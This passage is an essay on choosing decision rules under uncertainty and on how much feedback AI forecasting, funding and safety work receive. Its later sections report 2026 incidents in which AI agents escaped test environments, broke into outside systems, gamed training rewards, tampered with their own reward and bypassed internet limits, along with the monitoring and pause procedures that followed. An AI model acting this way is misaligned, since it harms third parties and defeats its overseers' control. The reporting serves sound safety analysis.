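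Results of this kind are often called no-free-lunch theorems. For example, suppose someone has to predict whether an event will happen in the third year after seeing whether it happened in each of the first two. There are four possible histories (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), and each can continue with a yes or a no, which makes eight possible sequences. Any prediction after a given history is right for one of the two continuations and wrong for the other, so every method is right in exactly four of the eight sequences. Predicting that the past will continue therefore does no better than predicting the opposite, and an elaborate method does no better than a coin toss.

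This tie holds only if all eight sequences count equally. In a world where every sequence was equally likely, nobody could learn anything from experience. The actual world has regularities, and a method does well when it suits them. The theorem therefore shows that simplicity alone can't justify a rule, but not that simple rules are unreliable. Anyone who prefers one rule to another is relying, knowingly or not, on some belief about the environment.

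Schurz thinks there must be rules for choosing a method that work across a wide range of environments, if not all of them, because people often choose well even though their surroundings keep changing.

### How hard it is to find a rule that fits

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics that evolution, culture and learning have fitted to the environment. They prefer this picture to classical theories of rationality partly because nobody could carry out the calculations those theories require. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) reply that finding a set of heuristics that fits the environment also requires an impossible calculation, even though each heuristic is easy to use.

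Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, extended this argument. They represent each heuristic as a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which either leads to an action or passes on to the next question. A funder's version might be: if the board can't dismiss the chief executive, decline; if outside experts have tested the laboratory's models, fund it; otherwise decline. A toolbox contains one or more such heuristics and a selector, which picks a heuristic by asking questions of the same kind. Their measure of how well a toolbox fits is

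fit = situations in which it picks a satisfactory action ÷ all situations.

The number of possible toolboxes grows very quickly as features are added. With ten possible actions and one feature to ask about, there are 1,080 toolboxes, and with five features there are more than 56 million. A shortcut could still make the search fast, but Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no method can solve it quickly in every case unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. If a search doubled in length with each added feature, 60 features would require about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take some 37 million years at a thousand steps a second.

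The problem remains hard under several conditions that one might expect to make it easy:

- The toolbox only has to reach a low standard of fit.
- Someone guarantees that a toolbox which fits well enough exists.
- There are only two possible actions.
- The toolbox contains only one heuristic.
- A fitting toolbox already exists, and the environment has changed in only one respect.

The last result is the most surprising, because it means that a small change in the world sometimes requires rebuilding the whole toolbox of rules. A funder who adjusts her rules slightly after every change could end up with rules that fit badly and that no small adjustment would improve.

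Rich and colleagues reject an argument that defenders of the toolbox might make, that evolution must have solved the problem somehow because people plainly have good heuristics. They reply that researchers chose both the tasks and the environments in the well-known successes. Picking a rule and then finding a setting that suits it is fairly easy, but this doesn't explain how anyone would find the right rule for a setting they didn't choose. They also reject luck as an explanation. If a coin lands tails a hundred times in a row, asking what is wrong with the coin is more sensible than calling it a fluke.

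Their proof concerns the worst case. They accept that real environments may have structure that makes the search manageable, and they regard finding it as the next task for research. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, have since offered a computational model of how people discover different heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, find that two rival theories of the mind also leave part of the difficulty to be explained by evolution, so the difficulty isn't a reason to reject heuristics in particular.

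The search for a rule starts from a table that shows which actions would be satisfactory in which situations. A funder can't fill in that table, because she doesn't know which laboratories were worth funding. For an institution, this is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of combinations. If a funder considers five yes-or-no features, there are only 32 kinds of laboratory, and a computer could quickly try a great many rules on them.

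### When the true value moves

If the true value changes after people have learned their rules, bias has to be measured from the new value. In that case, the argument from bias and variance may not be enough to show that simple rules have an advantage without a table of this kind.

The table does this for the earlier complex rule (average 10, variance 9) and simple rule (average 8, variance 1). It adds a second simple rule that errs in the other direction (average 12, variance 1).

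| True value after the change | Complex rule | Simple rule averaging 8 | Simple rule averaging 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4² + 9 = 25 | 2² + 1 = 5 | 6² + 1 = 37 |
| 10 (no change) | 0² + 9 = 9 | 2² + 1 = 5 | 2² + 1 = 5 |
| 11 | 1² + 9 = 10 | 3² + 1 = 10 | 1² + 1 = 2 |
| 12 | 2² + 9 = 13 | 4² + 1 = 17 | 0² + 1 = 1 |

Low variance is worth the same 8 points to both simple rules in every row, but the direction of the change decides which rule wins. The rule averaging 8 ties with the complex rule when the true value rises to 11, loses when it rises to 12, and wins easily when it falls to 6. In general,

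complex rule's error − error of the rule averaging 8 = 44 − 4 × true value.

The simple rule keeps its average lead of 4 points if the value is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount. This is a small argument for simple rules when conditions change unpredictably, but it applies equally to the other simple rule, which averages 12. The two simple rules are equally good before the change, but one can be far worse than the other afterwards. To choose between them, a forecaster needs some idea of whether the value is more likely to rise or fall. For instance, someone who expects AI systems to keep improving has a reason to avoid a rule that tends to underestimate them.

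### How long a record has to be

A track record could settle which rule is better, if it were long enough. Suppose that a rule makes a series of yes-or-no judgments, that each is right or wrong independently of the others, and that a useless rule is right half the time. A funder wants a test that a useless rule would pass only 5% of the time and a good rule would pass 80% of the time. If the good rule is right with probability p, the usual bell-curve approximation gives

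cases needed ≈ [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]².

For a rule that is right 60% of the time, this is (1.235 ÷ 0.1)², or about 153 cases.

The number of comparable cases depends on how often the decision comes up and how long conditions last. Suppose a decision comes up once a decade, and each decade has a 10% chance of changing conditions so much that the old cases no longer apply. Conditions then last ten decades on average, which gives about ten comparable cases. A research team that makes six publication decisions a year, in a field that changes completely every two years, has about twelve.

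With ten cases, the funder might require at least eight correct judgments. A useless rule would pass this test about 5.5% of the time, and the last column of the table gives the chance of passing for rules of different quality.

| How often the rule is right | Cases needed for the full test | Chance of at least 8 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 153 | 17% |
| 70% | about 37 | 38% |
| 80% | about 15 | 68% |
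| 90% | about 8 | 93% |

Ten cases are enough to identify a rule that is right 90% of the time, but rarely enough to identify one that is right 60% of the time, which would still be well worth having. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a rule is useless.

Testing many rules on the same few cases makes it more likely that a useless one will look good by chance. If the funder tests 20 useless rules whose successes are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one gets eight or more right. She could then adopt that rule in good faith and cite its record. Anyone who picks a rule by searching history for one that would have worked runs the same risk.

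A funder who has to choose might accept a less strict standard than 5% significance. But if she adopts any rule that was right in at least six cases out of ten, she will adopt 63% of the rules that are right 60% of the time and 38% of the useless ones, which are right half the time.

Knowledge of the task can make up for some missing cases. Suppose the funder has good reason to think that a rule is as likely to be right 80% of the time as to be useless. If its first four judgments are correct, the odds in its favor rise by a factor of

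0.8⁴ ÷ 0.5⁴ ≈ 6.6,

and she can be 87% confident that it is the good rule. If she had started at 10% because she had no idea why the rule would work, the same four successes would bring her only to 42%. This is why it makes sense to demand a longer record from a rule that nobody can explain.

Counting successes also treats every case as equally important. Bullock and Todd point out in *Made to Measure* that some problems come up much more often than others. Some also matter much more. A rule that gains 1 in each of 99 cases and loses 1,000 in the remaining one has an excellent record until the loss occurs. If a rule leads to a disaster once in 50 uses, ten uses have an 82% chance of passing without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 50 would take about 149 uses without a disaster.

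### Following the rules that have done best

Schurz and Thorn proposed a different answer to the selection problem in 2016. People could track how well each available rule has performed and give more weight to those that have done well so far, instead of working out which rule suits the environment. Schurz calls this meta-induction because it applies learning from the past to methods of prediction rather than to events.

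In the version that Thorn and Schurz describe in *Attractivity Weighting*, the forecaster does the following in each round:

1. She collects every rule's prediction, as a number between 0 and 1.
2. She compares each rule's average score so far with her own average score.
3. She gives each rule that has beaten her a weight equal to the difference, and gives every other rule a weight of zero.
4. She predicts the weighted average. If no rule has beaten her, she copies the one that has been most accurate when it made a prediction.
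5. She sees what happened and updates all the scores.

Suppose her own average is 0.6, and three rules have averages of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the first rule predicts that a rival laboratory will adopt a new safeguard and the second predicts that it won't, her forecast probability of adoption is (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 0.3, or about 67%.

Schurz proved that, in any environment, this method does at least as well in the long run as the best single rule it draws on. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the proof compares the forecaster only with the rules she has access to. If all of those rules are bad, she will do about as badly as the best one.

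Following only the current best rule has no such guarantee. Thorn and Schurz give the example of people looking for berries or fish. If everyone goes where the harvest was best last year, the place is crowded and they all do badly. Something similar could happen to AI funders who all copy last year's most successful grant. *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* describes the same kind of feedback, in which using a rule changes how well it works. Meta-induction can handle this because it divides weight among several rules and takes weight away from those that start to fail.

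But the guarantee is weak when there have been few trials. For a closely related version, whose weights depend exponentially on past scores, a standard result limits how much worse the forecaster can do than the best of ten rules. If errors run from 0 to 1 and there are T trials, then

average excess error ≤ √(ln 10 ÷ 2T).

Under the guarantee, the forecaster's average error can exceed the best rule's by at most 0.24 after 20 trials and about 0.03 after 1,000. If the best rule's average error is 0.2, the forecaster's could be as high as 0.44 after 20 trials, barely better than the 0.5 from always predicting 50% on yes-or-no questions. After 1,000 trials, it could be at most about 0.23.

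These are limits on the worst case, and in practice the method often learns faster. Thorn and Schurz tested it on the 20 data sets that Gigerenzer's group had used for take-the-best, with 1,000 simulated sequences of comparisons from each. Take-the-best was usually slightly ahead, but on 16 of the 20 data sets its lead never exceeded one percentage point. People may lose very little by using the safer method, at least on ordinary problems where they learn the right answer after every prediction.

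A funder usually doesn't learn the right answer, and because she sees only the results of her own choices, she can't score the rules she didn't follow. Some versions of meta-induction are designed for this kind of limited feedback, but they need more trials.

The guarantee also compares the forecaster with the best rule over the whole record. Suppose one rule is right in the first 50 trials and wrong in the next 50, and another does the reverse. Each is right half the time overall, so the forecaster is guaranteed only to be right about half the time, although someone who used the first rule for 50 trials and then switched to the second would never have been wrong.

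In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg also objects that people keep inventing new methods, so the set of rules to compare doesn't stay fixed. A later form of the guarantee covers sets that grow more slowly than exponentially, but it still requires a score after every round.

### When tradition stops helping

Nobody has scored rules such as "do not deceive" in this way, so the case for them rests on what earlier generations chose to pass on. In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began building mathematical models of when copying others is useful. They found that if the environment changes very slowly or not at all, people can do well with inborn behavior alone. If it changes very quickly, they have to learn for themselves. Copying is most useful when the environment changes at a moderate rate, especially if learning for oneself takes a lot of effort or is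 unreliable.

*Model 18*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, is a simple model of this kind. Everyone has a fitness of 1, plus a benefit b if they behave correctly. Individual learners work out what to do, which lowers their fitness by c. Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation and lose no fitness by doing so. In each generation, the environment changes with probability v, which makes every previously correct behavior wrong.

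To keep the algebra short, suppose that individual learners always find the correct behavior. In a population that consists almost entirely of individual learners, the average payoffs are

individual learner: 1 + b − c

copier: 1 + b(1 − v).

Copying is worthwhile if v, the chance of change per generation, is less than the cost divided by the benefit (c ÷ b). With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.2, v must be below 20%.

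As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and outdated behavior survives longer. The share of copiers therefore grows only until copying and individual learning work equally well. With the same benefit and cost, that share is 92% if the chance of change is 2% per generation, and 56% if it is 10%. At 20%, copying has no advantage over individual learning.

At the balance point, copiers do as well as individual learners, who do as well as they would if nobody copied. Alan Rogers drew attention to this odd result in 1988. The population gains nothing from having a tradition, even though copying helped the first people who tried it. Boyd and Richerson's models suggest that people do better if they combine copying with individual learning, relying on their own evidence when it is compelling and copying when it isn't.

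The pattern of environmental change matters as well as the rate. *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse* describes a model in which large changes are rare. Individual learning is a disadvantage during the long calm periods, so individual learners can die out. When the environment then changes, nobody is left to discover what works, and the population may collapse. Individual learning is more likely to survive if the disadvantage is small.

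Inherited rules in AI strategy don't all depend on the same part of the environment. The rule "publish your results" comes from fields where readers could do little harm with most findings, which may be less true of research on very capable AI. "Do not deceive" depends mainly on how people react when they discover a lie, and that is likely to change more slowly. A researcher who knows the reason for the publishing rule has some chance of noticing when it no longer applies, but one who has only copied the rule will probably not notice until publishing has caused harm.

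## How much feedback AI strategy has had

A researcher who relies on an old rule needs to find out when it stops working, and how soon she does depends on what she uses the rule for. Someone who predicts next year's AI systems can check the prediction next year. Engineers who try to keep AI agents inside a test environment have sometimes learned within weeks that they had failed. A funder who helped a young laboratory nine years ago may still not know whether she made the world safer. Kahneman and Klein's conditions, valid cues and a proper chance to learn them, could therefore hold for some judgments in AI strategy and not for others.

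### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular threat, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks their answers to the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. The table shows the probabilities they gave for four AI results that later happened.

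| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

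On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 1.91 and the experts' is 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible.

A 2.3% forecast isn't necessarily a mistake just because the event happens, since about one such event in 43 should. But both groups were too low on all four questions. They can't count this as four separate lessons, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If the errors on any two of the questions have a correlation of 0.8, the four together are worth only

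4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent questions. Nor would it have been safe to conclude that technology in general moves faster than people expect. The same forecasters were far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. These results support using simple rules for short-term forecasts, though predicting no change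 would have worked poorly for AI benchmarks.

A strategist would most like to know whether people who are good at short-term questions are also right about the long run, but the resolved questions don't help her much. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with the probabilities they gave for various disasters by 2100, so she can't pick the most accurate quarter and adopt their view of the danger from AI. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had described the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies".

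### Whether forecasters improved after being wrong

Later forecasts look better on some measures. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest project asked 421 people to predict AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reports that their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecasts were nearly as close on a test of machine-learning research, but too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and for the leading companies' yearly revenue ($16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion).

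These forecasters were a different group from those in 2022. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They also forecast only one year ahead. Those differences may explain more of their success than learning from earlier mistakes does. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of clear results did little to settle who was right about the longer run.

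The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows more clearly how people revise their views, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, about nine months apart. They rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and farming at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters may have made the larger change because they had noticed that they tended to underestimate AI, or they may just have moved closer to the experts. Nobody will know until 2040 whether the change made their forecasts more accurate.

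One forecast in the same survey soon looked too low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls below a given level. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. In 18 days, the record had made 84% of the rise that the median expert expected over more than eight months.

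No better model may appear this year, and the forecast may prove excellent. Otherwise, the experts will have underestimated AI again, four years after the tournament. Other forecasts from the survey will take much longer to check. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a demanding definition. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the likely year, and the superforecasters gave 2047.

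### Grading a detailed scenario

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland said in *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had made many of their predictions in numbers, which is more than most people who write about the future of AI do. Grading them still took a lot of judgment:

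- Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.
- METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in one version of the forecast and 0.66 times the pace in another. The slower verdict came from a graph that contained an error.
- Progress in how much AI speeds up AI research looked poor mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of the starting point.

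The choice of average changes the end date by about 11 months. The predicted progress from April 2025 to December 2027 takes 32 months. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same progress takes 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months and ends in the spring of 2029. At 84%, it takes about 38 months and ends in the summer of 2028.

In the summer of 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped some of the older predictions, including those on mid-2025 benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from faster progress.

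Kokotajlo's expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that companies would give up all their human programmers to keep. Never revising would make someone a worse forecaster, but frequent revision is not evidence that the latest date is closer to the truth.

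His best credential is a 2021 description of the next five years of AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got right, with a few exceptions. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, for example, and they came in late 2022. But that assessment comes from someone who also worked on *AI 2027*. People also remember the 2021 essay partly because it did so well, and if enough people make bold predictions, some will be right. *2025 in AI predictions* collects some less successful forecasts, such as Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year.

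Forecasters have clearly responded to being wrong, but there is little evidence that doing so has made them more accurate. In the earlier intelligence tournaments, people who returned after a year weren't significantly better than newcomers. Finding out whether AI forecasters improve with experience would require scoring the same people on similar questions over several years.

### What the summer of 2026 taught safety engineers

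In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What people could see | What they did |
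|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and others reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the problems in July didn't know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff on call decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An outage had made the problem hard to miss | OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests |
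| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI hadn't yet connected the break-in to its agents |
| 19 July | Another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found the connection | It told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

OpenAI found the connection only about eight weeks after the first signs, and partly by luck. It learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The warnings look obvious now, but how obvious they should have looked on 27 June depends on how many similar alerts had been harmless.

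After that, OpenAI learned quickly. It ran its current monitoring system on the records of the incident and found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also recreated the test and found that the instructions and protections in ordinary ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. Finally, it found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which gave them quick, clear feedback that taught the wrong lesson. In one case, an agent got full marks for copying the program it was supposed to recreate.

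OpenAI then changed its procedures. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in every test and training run that lets them use tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run, and it is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

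Outsiders could check only part of this. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that the request covered only 7 to 13 July. That left out most of the period in which OpenAI missed the warnings.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement also gave Anthropic a reason to check its own records. Anthropic began two days later, on 23 July, and a week later reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had given them some.

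In a later letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic would have found it unprompted. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, after the evidence had been in its files for about seven months. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

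Such events are so rare that an engineer might never develop a feeling for the danger just by watching tests. The first three incidents came from six of the roughly 141,000 runs Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. The true odds are uncertain because the runs weren't independent: four of the six attacked the same target in the same faulty test.

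Anthropic's first interpretation of the incidents was wrong, or at least too kind. In July it described them as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue with their task, and were reckless about the harm they might do. It also admits it relied too much on what a model said it believed.

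This view came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and watched what it did. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a recreated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models always said first, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

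Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an even more useful comparison. Researchers suspected that models learn harmful behavior from training tasks they can cheat on, so they trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, while the same model before this training did nothing as bad.

Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated that the models would behave this badly in the incidents, and the company has since added tests for this behavior. Other failures have no visible effects. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months Anthropic didn't run its biological-weapons filters on conversations with contractors. If nobody misused those conversations, nothing would have drawn attention to the gap.

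### A second warning in September

Nolan (2026) reports that after July, Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and OpenAI did so for two weeks. The pauses gave both companies time to test repairs, and OpenAI soon had evidence about how well its repairs worked.

On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its lessons, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and, within days, said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident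 in additional safeguards.

Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was allowed to do.

The events of September are mixed evidence about how much OpenAI had learned. It seems to have responded within days to a kind of problem that it had let run for weeks in the spring, but the problem had come back even though the company had just spent two months trying to prevent it. OpenAI had probably learned more about responding to escapes than about preventing them. Still, it found out within a month whether its repairs had worked, and almost nobody who funds a laboratory or argues for a pause ever gets that kind of feedback.

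### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Holden Karnofsky then led, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was a small nonprofit at the time. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, not from the money. Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

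It was easy to check that Karnofsky got the seat and kept it until 2021, but it is much less clear what the seat achieved. OpenAI set up a profit-making company in 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Several of its senior staff left and founded Anthropic, partly over concerns about safety. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

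Critics of the grant argue that it gave money and respectability to a company that later sped up the race, and that a board seat did little to restrain the company. Defenders can answer that $30 million was small compared with what OpenAI raised later, and that the grant gave people who worried about safety some influence while the company was still forming. Both sides accept nearly all of the history above but disagree about what would have happened without the grant.

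| If Open Philanthropy had refused | Then the grant probably |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and given the seat to someone less concerned about safety | Did some good |
| OpenAI would have grown more slowly, and so would its rivals | Did harm, unless the seat made up for it |
| Another company would soon have taken OpenAI's place | Made little difference |

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the grant did good or did harm. She thinks that what followed was 30% likely if it did harm and 25% likely if it did good. The chance that it did harm rises to

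(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 55%.

The numbers are invented, but the history is decisive only if it would have been much less likely under the opposite view. That seems hard to show, because one might expect roughly the same result, a successful OpenAI with a divided board, under either view.

The events of 2023 are also the best-known test of the rule of backing only laboratories whose boards can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI met that condition, but when its board dismissed Sam Altman, he was reinstated within days. This might show that the power to dismiss has little effect when employees and investors can threaten to leave, or that this board prepared badly and a better one would have succeeded. A funder would need to see more boards try to dismiss a chief executive to know which explanation is right.

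### Whether the warnings backfired

DiGiovanni suspects that early warnings about AI encouraged people to start AI companies, and Ngo agrees that some of the safety movement's actions backfired. Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, has provided some support for this. In 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in a lawsuit, that people probably couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that year. In 2023 Altman wrote publicly that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had done more than anyone to speed it up. He said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AI, helped the laboratory DeepMind find funding, and played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

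The opposing argument is that AI would have attracted money and talent anyway. A neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and large technology companies soon competed to hire the researchers. Google and Facebook built laboratories for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Altman may also have been teasing one of his sharpest critics. Even if he was serious, founders know more about why they started a company than about who would have started one in their place.

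The warnings also drew people into safety research, including many who now work at these laboratories. Judging the warnings as a whole would require knowing how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of them, how much safer it will be, and how to weigh one against the other.

Comparing laboratories doesn't solve this problem. Accident counts for laboratories whose founders worried about safety and those whose founders didn't would depend partly on how hard each laboratory searched. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it kept searching, and a company that never searched would have reported none. According to Axios, Meta also said in the weeks after the July break-in that its models had hacked real systems in tests, but this doesn't establish that the worried founders did no better. The laboratories also hire one another's staff and react to one another's releases. If OpenAI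 made Google hurry, Google can't serve as an example of what happens without OpenAI.

Researchers at Anthropic could compare a model with a copy they had trained differently, but nobody can observe how things would have gone if Yudkowsky had kept quiet in 2015.

### Measures that wear out

Even where feedback comes quickly, people can learn from it only if it keeps measuring the same thing. The hardest part of FrontierMath, called Tier 4, started in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that a model scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last remaining problem. Between the two scores, Epoch AI had corrected the problems and cut the set to 43, so the scores don't measure quite the same thing. Epoch AI has since declared the test exhausted, so a forecaster who had learned how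 fast its scores rise could no longer use that knowledge.

Models are also outgrowing the tasks METR uses to measure their time horizons. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model it added that month already had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" at a 50% success rate, compared with 3.1 hours at 80%. The median expert on the forecasting panel predicted that the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours in 2030. If the ratio between the two horizons stays at about five to one, the 50% horizon would then be around 40 hours, far beyond what the current tasks can measure. METR will probably need longer tasks before anyone can grade that forecast properly.

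A broken measure can make good forecasters look bad. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming problems, was 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also counted slow progress on it against their scenario. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the result. Then OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct answers, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved everything else and failed all of these would score

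(500 − 82) ÷ 500 ≈ 84%.

This isn't a strict ceiling, since models had between them passed 87% of the problems at least once. But a forecaster who lowered her expectations of AI because of her score on this question may have been learning from a faulty test.

AI forecasters sometimes lose the measure they were predicting, whereas weather forecasters can rely on "rain" keeping the same meaning. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category before the question could be answered.

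### Where the conditions hold

The table rates each kind of judgment by the feedback that people have had so far.

| Judgment | Speed of feedback | Clarity | Number of trials | Kahneman and Klein's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting AI benchmarks and revenue | Months to a few years | Good until the measure breaks | Dozens of questions, with closely related errors | Partly met |
| Predicting AI's long-run effects | Decades | Unknown | None yet | Not met |
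| Keeping AI agents under control | Minutes to months | Good on whether an agent got out, poor on why | Many thousands of runs, but few known serious incidents | Met for some routine failures |
| Founding, funding or warning about laboratories | Years, if it comes at all | Poor, because nobody sees the alternative | A handful of decisions, all different | Not met |

Short-term forecasts have valid cues because trends in AI have often continued, and a person who follows them closely might develop a useful sense of what comes next. But simple rules did at least as well as individuals in the 2022 tournament, and each question is useful for only a few years of practice. A funder who needs a short-term forecast should probably extend the trend, compare the result with the median of many forecasters, and give little extra weight to anyone's intuition.

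Safety engineers come closest to the firefighters and nurses whose intuitions Kahneman and Klein trust. They can run a test thousands of times, change one thing, and see the result the same day. An engineer who has read many records of agents trying to cheat may well sense that something is wrong before she can say what. She has had much less chance to learn what a dangerous escape looks like, and the staff on call on 27 June received alerts but let the test continue. Her experience also goes out of date quickly, because the next model may fail in ways the last one didn't.

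Choices such as the 2017 grant have had no comparable feedback. Even a grantmaker who has funded laboratories for ten years has had almost no feedback on whether that funding made the world safer.

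## What rare decisions in business and politics show

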